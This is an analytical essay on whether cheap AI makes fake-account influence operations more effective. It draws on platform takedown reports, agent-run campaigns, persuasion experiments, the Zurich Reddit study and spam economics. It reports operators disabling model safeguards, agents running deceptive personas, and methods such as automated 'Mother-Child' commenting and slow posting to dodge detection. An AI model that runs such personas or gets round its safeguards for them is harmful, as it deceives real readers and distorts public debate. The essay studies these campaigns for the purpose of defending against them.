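In July 2024 the US government disrupted a network on X whose operators used software to create fake profiles in bulk. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024), Russia's state news network, RT, developed the software, and Russia's Federal Security Service operated the network. The department searched 968 accounts and seized two internet domains. The operators created the profiles with the help of AI, many of them for fictitious Americans, and used them to promote messages that suited the Russian government. X then suspended "the remaining" accounts, so some of the 968 were evidently already gone.

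Software of this kind adds to *F*, the fixed costs, and reduces the labour in *a*. In this case, people still ran the accounts after the software created the profiles. AI agents could take over that work too, but reports from 2026 differ on how much of it operators have handed over.

### Two Iranian networks on Instagram

Meta publishes the most detailed record of removals. The March 2026 edition of its *Adversarial Threat Report* describes six networks that the company removed in the last quarter of 2025. The August 2026 edition mainly covers the first half of that year.

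One of the March networks came from Iran and had 302 accounts, nearly all on Instagram. A small group of "creators", including a supposed American political scientist and a supposed Albanian cartoonist, wrote the posts. A larger group of simpler accounts liked, shared and commented on them. The operators used AI to make several matching photographs of each invented creator. The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026) reports that the operation began on X in 2024 and expanded to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025. Meta detected it there late that year from its coordinated behaviour and links to earlier Iranian operations. About 41,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, but Meta found negligible engagement from real communities.

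After losing the first network, the operators soon returned and spent less on *a*, presumably because they no longer expected a long *D*. Some of their new accounts did little except comment on protests inside Iran, while others posed as Americans and stayed mostly inactive, probably in reserve. Meta's software removed some of these accounts, and its investigators removed the rest.

The August report describes a much smaller Iranian network of four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, with about 79,400 followers. Its operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities, ran political meme accounts and connected only through North American internet addresses. Meta found them in an internal investigation but did not publish a start date or the signal that led to their discovery. A Meta spokesperson described the network's reach as "moderate" and its engagement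 as "meaningful but limited" in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The operators also asked prominent politicians and news outlets to collaborate on posts, without success.

This network had about 2,600 followers per Instagram account, 18 times as many as the earlier one. AI may have had little to do with the difference, because people follow meme accounts for entertainment. Meta also didn't say how many of the followers were genuine.

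### Generative AI in every network

Meta identified some use of generative AI in every influence network in its August report. Some operators used it for little more than profile photos, while others used it for text, images and video of the same invented person. In a Russian network that promoted the fake International Burke Institute, the invented analysts had AI-generated faces and talked to the camera in videos. Meta found this network after receiving information from OpenAI, which had investigated the same operation, so the two companies' reports describe one case.

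The most automated example was an Israeli influence-for-hire network with 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts. It connected its software to a commercial AI service, which wrote comments to suit each post. Clusters of simple accounts then published the comments under the main accounts' posts to make the main accounts look popular, a method the operators called "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram. Its targets included France, Britain and Togo, and Meta believes it had several paying clients.

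A small network can use AI heavily. In the March report, Meta attributed a network of 37 Facebook and Instagram accounts to the Pakistani military's public relations wing. Its operators used AI to choose targets, write in English and Urdu, and create video "journalists" who appeared in interviews. Meta began the investigation after a tip from another company.

Meta concludes that behaviour-based detection still works against operations that use AI, though it expects defenders to lose their advantage eventually. Its evidence, like that from the AI companies' takedowns, covers only the operations that investigators caught. In August, Meta wrote that it had not yet seen hostile operators use AI agents at scale.

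### Doppelgänger changes its methods

The Russian operation Doppelgänger has relied on volume since late 2024. On Meta's services, it runs ads with a short text over an image, with no link and no attempt to build an audience. Meta's software usually blocks them before anyone sees them. For such an operation, *D* is close to zero, so it can continue only if *a* is very low or its sponsors don't mind the waste.

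In late January 2026 the advertisements stopped for more than a month. They returned in March with a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. Meta removed the accounts and Pages involved before the vote. By late May the operation was again targeting France and Germany, but no longer Israel.

The organisations behind Doppelgänger had meanwhile started several smaller campaigns that invested more in each identity. One of these organisations, the Russian public relations and technology company Social Design Agency, ran two false news brands with 14 accounts and seven Pages, which had about 1,300 followers. Another, ANO Dialog, is a state-linked body founded by the Moscow city government. Its network of 38 accounts and 13 Pages supported a party in Armenia's June election and also targeted Armenians abroad. One probable AI persona, "Ani, 25", supposedly divided her time between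 Berlin and Yerevan. A third network published opinion polls with leading questions about Moldovan politics, then advertised the results as neutral statistics.

Meta linked ANO Dialog's work to Doppelgänger partly because both had hired the same contractor and sent readers through chains of redirected links. Using an AI model that writes better posts would not have hidden either connection.

Meta attributes the change of method to years of enforcement. That is plausible, but the elections in Hungary and Armenia could explain the new targets on their own, and Meta has an interest in believing that its defences work. The Iranian operators responded to removal by doing the opposite, replacing careful personas with quickly made ones. Removal evidently changes what operators do, but these cases don't show whether it generally leads them to spend more or less on each account.

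### The agent-run campaigns

The strongest claims about agents come from a September 2026 New York Times investigation, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). Unnamed US officials and security researchers told the newspaper that groups in Iran, China and Israel had built agents on open-weight Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents reportedly opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, then posted and coordinated their messages with minimal human involvement. The officials considered the Iranian and Chinese campaigns state-backed and traced two Israeli ones to private companies. They called the campaigns crude and said that in most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse such work.

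The Iranian campaign is almost certainly the 35-account network in Meta's August report. The officials described fake Americans in major cities who tagged journalists and politicians, shared memes and anti-Republican views, and had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta's description matches on every point. However, Meta attributed only some of the content to AI and mentioned neither agents nor a Chinese model. Meta has confirmed that the network existed, who it imitated and how many followers it had, but the claim that agents opened and ran the accounts comes from the officials and researchers. Both descriptions could be accurate, since 35 agent-run accounts would hardly count as extensive use at scale.

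The newspaper also quoted Meta's remark that AI was "embedded within automated systems". In the report, the phrase appears in a sentence about what recent developments "suggest", after the example of the Israeli network's commenting software. The remark isn't independent confirmation that agents handled whole campaigns.

One of the two Israeli companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. According to a US security official, its agents created thousands of accounts across four platforms over the summer. The accounts replied to discussions of Israel's approaching national election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

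IntelEye disputes the purpose of this work and some of the details. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the newspaper that the firm does not run influence campaigns and was studying how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). He confirmed that the firm had used the Chinese model DeepSeek. He said the firm had bought 10,000 accounts and given agents control of them, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to attract engagement, without much success.

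Posting on both sides of an argument is consistent with a research project, but also with an operator trying to inflame the debate or test a product. Whatever the operator's motive, a false identity deceives the real people who read the comments.

The disagreement over whether the agents created the accounts or the firm bought them matters more for costs. If Sellek is right, the agents took over accounts that someone else had already got past the platforms' registration checks, so the case is not evidence of whether agents can open accounts cheaply. Most of the accounts the firm bought would also have been worthless. At the 10 cents per basic account assumed earlier, 10,000 accounts would cost $1,000, or $1 for each of the 1,000 that worked, the same tenfold increase that Twitter's suspensions caused in 2013.

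Nothing connects IntelEye to the Israeli network in Meta's report, which targeted other countries. The second Israeli company in the newspaper's investigation could be responsible for that network, but this is a guess, so the company and the network can't confidently be counted as separate cases.

### Two hundred thousand accounts on X

On 27 August 2026, the day Meta published its report, X announced that its safety team had identified about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. X said about 200 of them had posted about data centres and electricity "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate". Axios' headline, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), made a much stronger claim than X's announcement.

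Darren Linvill of Clemson University checked a small part of this by searching his team's data from suspended X accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views within days.

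Linvill's search could have missed accounts that never used the hashtag. He shared his spreadsheet with Business Insider but has not published it. Still, his findings agree with what he said before the announcement in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (June 2026), that his team hadn't found much evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort against data centres.

No outsider has been able to check the other 199,800 accounts. X named none of them and did not identify an operator. DiResta points out that X only implied that it had removed them, and that the 200 could have been a dedicated campaign or one theme in a much larger spam operation. She also thinks some of the accounts may belong to a group criticising data centres that OpenAI exposed in June. If so, treating X's and OpenAI's announcements as separate cases would count one failed campaign twice.

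### The cases compared

The account figures in the table exclude Pages. A network's time in operation differs from *D*, because an operator can replace individual accounts many times while the network continues.

| Network | Accounts | Known time in operation | Followers | Role of AI | What exposed or linked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bot farm, 2024 | 968 on X | No dates in the announcement | No figure | Created profiles | Government investigation |
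| Iran, targeting the US, 2025 | 302 | A few months on Instagram | 41,000 | Photos of personas | Coordinated behaviour, links to earlier operations |
| Iran, targeting Azerbaijan, 2025 | 727 | About three years | 34,000 on Instagram, 4,000 on Pages | None mentioned | Not disclosed |
| Pakistani military, 2025 | 37 | No dates given | 64,000 on Pages, 5,000 on Instagram | Targeting, text, video | Tip from another company |
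| Iran, targeting the US, 2026 | 35 | Active in the first half of 2026 | 79,400 | Some content (Meta); every stage (US officials) | Internal investigation |
| Israeli influence-for-hire | 1,259 | No dates given | 248,000 on Instagram, 32,500 on Pages | Automated comments | Regional investigation |
| ANO Dialog, Armenia | 38 | No dates given | 10,400 on Instagram, 9,600 on Pages | Photos and videos of personas | Shared contractor and redirect methods |
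| IntelEye | About 1,000 working | Summer 2026 | No figure | Agents ran the accounts | Not disclosed |
| X's suspected Chinese bot farm | About 200,000 | Days, for the posts Linvill found | Almost none, for the same posts | Some cartoons | Not disclosed |

### More networks, larger ones or longer-lived ones?

Meta is not disclosing influence networks at a higher rate than before, as it might if cheap AI had given operators a growing advantage. *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an independent tally of Meta's disclosures, counts 214 operations from April 2018 to the end of 2025, or about 28 a year. Meta's two 2026 reports describe at least 18 networks over roughly nine months, counting the three offshoots of Doppelgänger, or about 24 a year.

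The comparison is rough because the tally includes some threats other than influence networks. A steady count may also reflect a steady number of investigators. If a team can finish about two dozen cases a year, it will report about two dozen whether operators are running 50 networks or 500. TikTok's figure of 38 networks in six months has the same limitation, and a single figure can't show a trend.

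The networks have not clearly grown either. The median network had about 120 accounts in Meta's March report and 34 among the nine main case studies in its August report. Two reports are too few to establish a decline, but neither shows any sign of the thousands of convincing personas that some researchers expected. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of an operation's size. A network from France and Spain that promoted Russian interests had only 14 accounts, but it also ran 24 Pages with about 184,000 followers and spent about $21,400 on advertising.

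Very large networks existed before AI-written posts. Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, reports that Twitter suspended a Chinese network of about 200,000 accounts in 2019, and another with 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 amplifiers in 2020. X's 2026 announcement also described a network of about 200,000 accounts.

The largest groups of accounts in Meta's August report had commercial purposes. Meta removed about 575,000 accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan and left mostly dormant, probably to sell later as established accounts. At 10 cents each, opening them would have cost $57,500. Text detectors can't identify dormant accounts because they publish nothing, and AI-written posts make no difference to these accounts until somebody uses them. In January Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the Chinese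 government had a similar stock of 5 to 10 million accounts from before X restricted registration, though he published no evidence for the number.

The evidence is thinnest on how long networks last before they are removed. Meta gave start dates for only some of the networks it removed in late 2025. An Iranian network that targeted Americans lasted a few months on Instagram, and a Russian one aimed at Africa had begun in August. A network that Meta attributed to the Moscow news aggregator Ruposters had been running since early 2025, and its Pages had about 238,000 followers. The longest-running network targeted Azerbaijan and had been active since 2022. Meta credited its elaborate personas and did not mention AI.

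These dates can't show whether agents help accounts last longer. A network that began using agents in January 2026 could have used them for at most eight months before Meta published its August report, however well it was hidden. The most durable networks may still be running and may not appear in any list of removals for years.

### Fewer posts from the same number of accounts

Counting accounts that are still active avoids part of this problem. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* used machine learning to identify accounts on X that covertly promoted Russian or Chinese interests, and compared 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each country's total fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 accounts without a major increase, while their volume of posts fell by half.

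Operators put more work into the posts that remained. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among the pro-Russian accounts and doubled among the pro-Chinese ones. The median number of languages rose from two to six among the pro-Russian accounts. Both groups posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian accounts went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person does when asleep. Operators also reused old accounts for new campaigns instead of opening new accounts.

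Two Six sells detection, so it benefits if customers believe that fake accounts are becoming more sophisticated. The fall in volume helps its sales less, which makes that finding a little more credible. But the company's detector might miss more posts as accounts behave more like people. Its models had an average precision of 86% and a recall of 83%, and an account is harder to classify when it posts slowly and pauses for hours to imitate sleep. The steady number of accounts is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

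The study also leaves out the accounts that agents would be most likely to produce. It covers persistent accounts that sometimes openly favour Russia or China, but not throwaway accounts that push a single story or disguised accounts that discuss only another country's politics. X's short-lived data-centre accounts and Iran's fake American personas would probably not qualify. Two Six's conclusion that operators are not widely using agents to open accounts therefore applies only to established networks on one platform.

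The operators of those networks published less text even though it had become almost free to produce. Halving the posts from each account roughly doubles the cost per post, but it may also make the accounts harder to detect, as posting less did in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's Telegram test.

Most of the accounts still had almost no audience, and the typical one received one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. But each year Two Six found about 15 pro-Russian accounts that had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post, some from other fake accounts. In 2026, 72% of this small group's posts were original, compared with 10% across all the accounts in the study, which means much of the network was repeating what a few accounts had written.

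## Do more fake accounts buy more influence?

An operator pays for accounts that almost nobody sees as well as the few with large followings. Whether a larger network is worth its cost therefore depends on what the extra accounts achieve.

### What an account-day is worth

A campaign to change minds succeeds only if people see a post, believe it and act on it. The value of a day's work by one account is therefore

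**views × share of views that persuade × share of persuaded people who act × value of one action**

Suppose each of the mining network's 500 daily posts gets 20 views. If one view in 10,000 persuades a resident to support the mine, and one in ten of those residents writes to the council, the posts produce one letter every ten days. At 60 cents per account-day, each letter costs the firm $600. These rates are invented, but the number of letters is the product of views and the two response rates, so even a well-written post produces no letters if nobody sees it.

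Doubling the network doubles the number of letters only if the new accounts reach new readers. Suppose each account reaches a random 5% of the town's 5,000 adults. Twenty accounts reach 64% of them and 40 reach 87%, so doubling the cost raises the audience by about a third. Going from 100 accounts to 200 adds almost nobody, because the first 100 already reach more than 99%.

Accounts do not all have equal influence. Recommendation systems, the software that chooses which posts each user sees, tend to favour posts that people already engage with, and new accounts have few followers to provide that early engagement. Operators try to create it with repeated posts and fake likes. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* (2026), an analysis of 25 million tweets from seven state campaigns, lists as a myth the belief that operations make their own posts go viral.

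Influence can vary widely between accounts. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, a study by the think tank CSIS, examined 19 Bluesky accounts that CSIS suspected of spreading Iranian narratives in March 2026, though it did not establish who ran them. Two of the accounts attracted more reposts than the next three combined. The 19 accounts' messages circulated in 15 communities of users and rarely crossed between them. Eleven of those communities relied heavily on a single account. A second account in the same community may therefore add little influence, while one that gains a following in a new community could add a lot.

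### What Americans saw of the Russian accounts in 2016

The best evidence on a real campaign comes from Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign and collected the posts from those users' feeds. They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from a Russian account.

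That total looks smaller next to the other posts in people's feeds. In the last month of the campaign, respondents received an average of about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. If the Russian accounts had doubled their output and every extra post had reached the same people, their share of these posts would have risen from about 3% to 5%.

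The posts also went largely to people who needed no persuading. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, and 10% of respondents accounted for 98% of all exposures. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions, their sense of how polarised the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated the effect on Donald Trump's vote at −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

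The study was not an experiment, so it cannot prove that the campaign had no effect. It covers only Twitter, and a post that appeared in someone's feed may have gone unread. It also leaves out the hacking of political opponents and the effect of the scandal itself on Americans' trust in their elections.

Just 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian content in people's feeds. If an operator doubled such a network by adding only accounts like the other 99%, exposure would rise by about 11%. If each new account had the same chance as the existing ones of joining the top 1%, exposure would double on average. Buying more cheap accounts can then make sense, even though nearly all of them will add little exposure. However, most people saw the Russian posts because ordinary users they followed had retweeted them, so the most widely seen accounts needed real people to spread their posts.

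### The argument that swarms will be different

Schroeder and colleagues argue in a 2026 *Science* article that the Russian campaign is a poor guide to what AI agents could do. They attribute part of its weakness to its human staff, who could not work fast enough or test enough variations. A swarm of agents could map a social network, find a receptive community and spend months in it, learning its slang and copying whatever messages worked best.

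The agents would influence people mainly by appearing to agree with one another. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and they give more weight to several independent voices than to one person repeating themselves. If 30 fictional residents with different jobs and grievances all come to support the mine, a real resident may conclude that opinion in the town has shifted. The 5,000-person example omits this effect because it assumes that a second account reaching the same reader is wasted.

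Schroeder and colleagues base some of this argument on things that have happened, citing the DC Weekly study, laboratory experiments in which chatbots changed firmly held beliefs, and the use of deepfakes in several countries' 2024 elections. Their central claim, that swarms could infiltrate communities and manufacture consensus there, is a forecast. They call the harms conditional and expect them mainly where platforms reward coordinated messages and engagement. They also mention trends that could limit the harm, such as growing scepticism about unverified posts.

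The agent-run campaigns that US officials described in 2026 confirm part of the forecast, but no published case shows a swarm changing what a community believes.

The disagreement is about why the Russian campaign achieved so little. If its staff were too slow and too few, AI solves that problem, but more personas won't help if the audience already had firm opinions and 141 other political posts a day to look at. Eady and colleagues' figures favour the second explanation, although the Russian accounts were not trying to win over one small community, as a swarm might.

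### How far can a language model move an opinion?

Experiments since 2025 leave little doubt that language models can persuade people who are paying attention. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o moved them about 10 points towards the position it argued for, compared with about 7 points for reading a 200-word message.

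*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled persuaders, including world-champion debaters who could win £1,000 prizes. In the first experiment, the models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again after a median of ten months, most of the effect had gone.

A third experiment tested persuasion in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The table converts this experiment's results from a five-point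 scale to a 100-point scale.

| Experiment | What participants encountered | Immediate effect | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One conversation with GPT-4o | 10 points | 36–42% of the effect after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One 200-word message | 7 points | No figure |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | One conversation, typically 14 minutes | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
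| Velez and colleagues, 2026 | One openly persuasive conversation | 12 points | No figure |
| Velez and colleagues, 2026 | Eight weeks of occasional hidden persuasion | 1 point | No figure |

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in which AI-written messages shifted opinions even on polarised subjects such as an assault weapons ban. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential candidates with a chatbot. About a third of the change in their views lasted for weeks, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

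The experiments give less support to the idea that AI will persuade people by tailoring its messages. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, giving the model personal information about each participant increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Neither study tested an agent that had spent months in a community, which is what Schroeder and colleagues have in mind.

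### Attentive participants and passing readers

Researchers pay participants to read an argument to the end and ask for their opinion straight afterwards, and nobody in the conversation argues the other side. Participants in the *Nature* experiment also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. By contrast, a person scrolling through a feed may look at a post for two seconds, and the next post may contradict it.

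Velez and colleagues chose a topic that comes up easily in conversations about work and money, and added prompts to encourage such conversations when too few occurred. Even so, 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the message. The opinions of those who did shifted only about twice as far as the group average, so the rarity of the message explains only part of the weak result. A typical message was also short, at 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

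Unlike a chatbot that people use for other things, a fake account can go straight to a political argument and wait for readers there. But it has to keep its posts short and slow to avoid being spotted, which removes AI's advantage over skilled people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the models normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered within a second, which would give a fake account away. When the researchers made one model write about 55 words and wait a minute and a half, as the debaters did, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had trained against it. The mining firm can therefore match a champion debater's persuasiveness for a fraction of a cent, but only with readers who stay for about six exchanges.

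A false identity may still make the argument more persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested conversations in which ChatGPT defended economists' consensus view, and found that people who thought it was politically biased were harder to convince. By contrast, researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. If both results apply to social media, a fictional resident would be more convincing if it hid its link to the mining company, but hiding its use of a language model would not help.

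### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment under conditions closer to those of a real operation. Their accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments over several months on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to change it. The experiment caused a scandal when the forum's moderators made it public in April 2025. The accounts had posed as people including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used a model to guess the other person's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

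None of the forum's users had agreed to take part, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. People had discussed painful subjects with someone they believed had lived through them. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. That check could not protect users from being deceived. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

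A draft reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. This is weaker evidence of superhuman persuasion than it sounds, because the human comments presumably included many casual remarks, while every AI comment was a serious attempt to persuade. Users of r/ChangeMyView have also asked to hear opposing arguments, so an operator there has attentive readers from the start, which is rare elsewhere. The result came from a small group of accounts writing good replies, so it is little help in judging the value of having thousands.

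### What AI-assisted campaigns have achieved

Reports on actual operations describe more output but little response. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine cases for Graphika in November 2025 and concluded that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, but that their content stayed poor and few real people engaged with it. DiResta has written that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta accepts that AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they influence public opinion.

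Views and comments can also suggest different levels of influence. One network in Graphika's review, Shadow Play, published more than 4,500 pro-China videos on at least 30 YouTube channels. The channels collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but some videos had no comments. Many of the views could be fake, or many people could have watched without reacting.

A campaign can also succeed without changing anyone's opinion, by changing what people talk about. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University measured this for Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents scandals about President Zelenskyy, and they explain their method in Jackson and Hendrix's interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026). Each of the 11 stories they studied contained a word that people had rarely used about Zelenskyy, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so they could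 count the posts on X that mentioned him together with that word before and after the story appeared. In the week after it appeared, a story made up about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy on average.

That is a large share for an invented story, although it includes posts mocking or correcting it. The stories were also well documented, and researchers are more likely to document the ones that spread. Linvill argues that such talk can mislead policymakers about what the public believes. The campaign relied mainly on influencers who already had followers, and a thousand new accounts without followers would not have replaced them.

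### When volume alone pays

Adding fake accounts most clearly pays off for fake engagement. A like counts whether or not it persuades anyone, so 2,000 fake accounts deliver twice as many likes as 1,000. At the prices the NATO StratCom team paid, one euro cent buys about four likes, views, comments or shares. Faking engagement is profitable as long as somebody, such as an advertiser or a contractor's client, pays by the number of interactions and the platform does not remove them.

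Harassment only has to reach its victim, who usually reads their replies. The mining network's 500 daily posts are lost in a national debate, but they would overwhelm a local campaigner who received them all, at a cost of $60 a day. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to make such abuse look spontaneous and to adapt it to the victim's responses. The victim may withdraw from public life before anyone works out that the critics are fake. More accounts are harder to block, but beyond some point they add little because nobody can read 50,000 abusive posts a day.

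A scammer needs to persuade only a few people, and only briefly. At 60 cents per account-day, a scammer who takes $1,000 from each victim breaks even with one victim per 1,667 account-days. In a real-money test in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The AI's effect on a new donation decision had disappeared about four and a half months later, which would matter to a political campaign but not to a scammer. Giving part of a bonus to a well-known charity is much easier than sending savings to a stranger, so the experiment does not show how many people a scammer would defraud. Extra accounts are profitable for a scammer as long as they reach new potential victims.

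An operator can also write for chatbots, which learn from web pages and search them for answers, so a false claim may reach people who never see the original. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies' software will collect them. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, August 2026) describes a fake American institute created by a marketing firm working for the Israeli government. The institute published more than 100 reports in little more than a week, apparently aimed at search engines and AI assistants.

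Publishing more reports may help most on obscure subjects, where a chatbot finds few other sources, but the number published does not show how often chatbots repeated them. A single item can also be enough to get a falsehood repeated. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from one Russia-linked video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Websites and videos that chatbots can find are probably more useful for influencing their answers than another thousand social media accounts.

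## Can fees and pressure on suppliers make fake accounts unprofitable?

Sending email was nearly free long before writing social media posts was, but spammers still had to cover their costs. The best available precedent for fake accounts is what happened when defenders raised those costs or cut off spammers' income.

### What a million spam messages earned

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how many sales spam produced. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages so that they led to harmless copies of the advertised websites. Over 26 days, almost 350 million messages for an online pharmacy produced 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.5 million messages. The orders would have been worth $2,731.88.

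The pharmacy campaign brought in about $7.80 per million messages. Spam-sending services charged around $80 per million, and the pharmacy would probably have kept half of the revenue. A spammer who hired such a service would have lost money unless the service cut its price by 95%. Because the Storm botnet kept sending the messages, the researchers suspected that its owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves. They cautioned against applying a rate based on 28 orders to other campaigns, but thought the profit might be small enough for new defences to threaten it.

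Blacklists of internet addresses had already pushed spammers into sending through hijacked computers, and content filters had pushed them into using software that made every message different. Spammers were therefore varying their wording automatically years before language models could do it well. They also sent more messages to make up for the blocked ones.

Spam still made up 44.99% of email traffic in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). Another company estimated 65% for June 2004, though the two may have measured it differently. Most people see little of this spam because filters divert it. A filtering mistake is also less serious than wrongly removing an account, because the recipient can still find a genuine email in the junk folder.

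### Pressure on the banks

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. The team collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, replica goods and software.

A spammer could buy a new domain name for less than a dollar and switch web servers just as easily, but replacing a bank took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept spammers as customers. In *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), Virus Bulletin welcomed the finding but doubted that closing the accounts would end spam, because spammers had recovered from earlier setbacks and much spam did not sell anything directly.

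Brand owners soon tested the idea by making undercover purchases and reporting the sellers to the card networks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes for two years and compared 48 merchant accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had gone out of use without a complaint.

| Result of the researchers' next purchase | After a complaint | No complaint |
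|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 11% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| Failed | 21% | 18% |

Complaints mostly made sellers change banks. Changing was expensive, because a seller could lose weeks of sales and the old bank might keep more than $1 million that it had held back to cover refunds. Few sellers closed as a result, except in the software trade, where 6 of 16 complaints were followed by a failed purchase. The campaign in that trade pursued every seller and reported each new account as it appeared. At least two counterfeit software programmes survived by dropping the complaining company's products, although a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote in late 2011 that all of them had closed.

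Drug sellers had more money and more ways to adapt. Some disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. Others demanded identity documents from new customers to keep out undercover buyers, which also drove away genuine customers. One person who advertised for such a seller said only about 10% of orders went through after the change.

The comparison with fake accounts fails when the operator isn't selling anything. A ministry that runs accounts posing as residents takes no card payments from their readers, so there is no merchant account to close. Some spammers didn't need card payments either, because they promoted cheap shares they already owned and profited when the price rose. Sellers of fake engagement are more exposed to this pressure because they have to collect money from customers, although they can ask for cryptocurrency.

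Platforms such as X can charge for accounts because only the platform can open them. Email providers lack this advantage because anyone can set up an email server.

### Charging for each message

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle before sending each email. The puzzle would depend on the message, the time and the recipient, so a spammer would have to solve a new one for every recipient. Solving it might take ten seconds, while the recipient's computer could check the answer in a hundredth of a second. Recipients could exempt their regular correspondents. A trusted agent with a secret shortcut for solving the puzzles could send approved bulk mail for a fee.

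The difficulty is choosing a price that stops only spammers. Laurie and Clayton calculated this price in two ways in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004).

They first asked what would make spam unprofitable. The highest price they found advertisers willing to pay was 0.1 cents per message. At that price, a puzzle would have to limit each computer to 2,000 messages a day, or one every 43 seconds. An average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so the limit was 33 times normal use. But spammers could buy machines that solved puzzles four times as fast as the slowest ones, which reduced the limit to about eight times normal use.

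Spammers could also solve the puzzles on hijacked computers. If they had a million, each computer would have to be limited to 250 messages a day, about four times normal use, to keep them from sending too much. Each puzzle would then have to take nearly six minutes.

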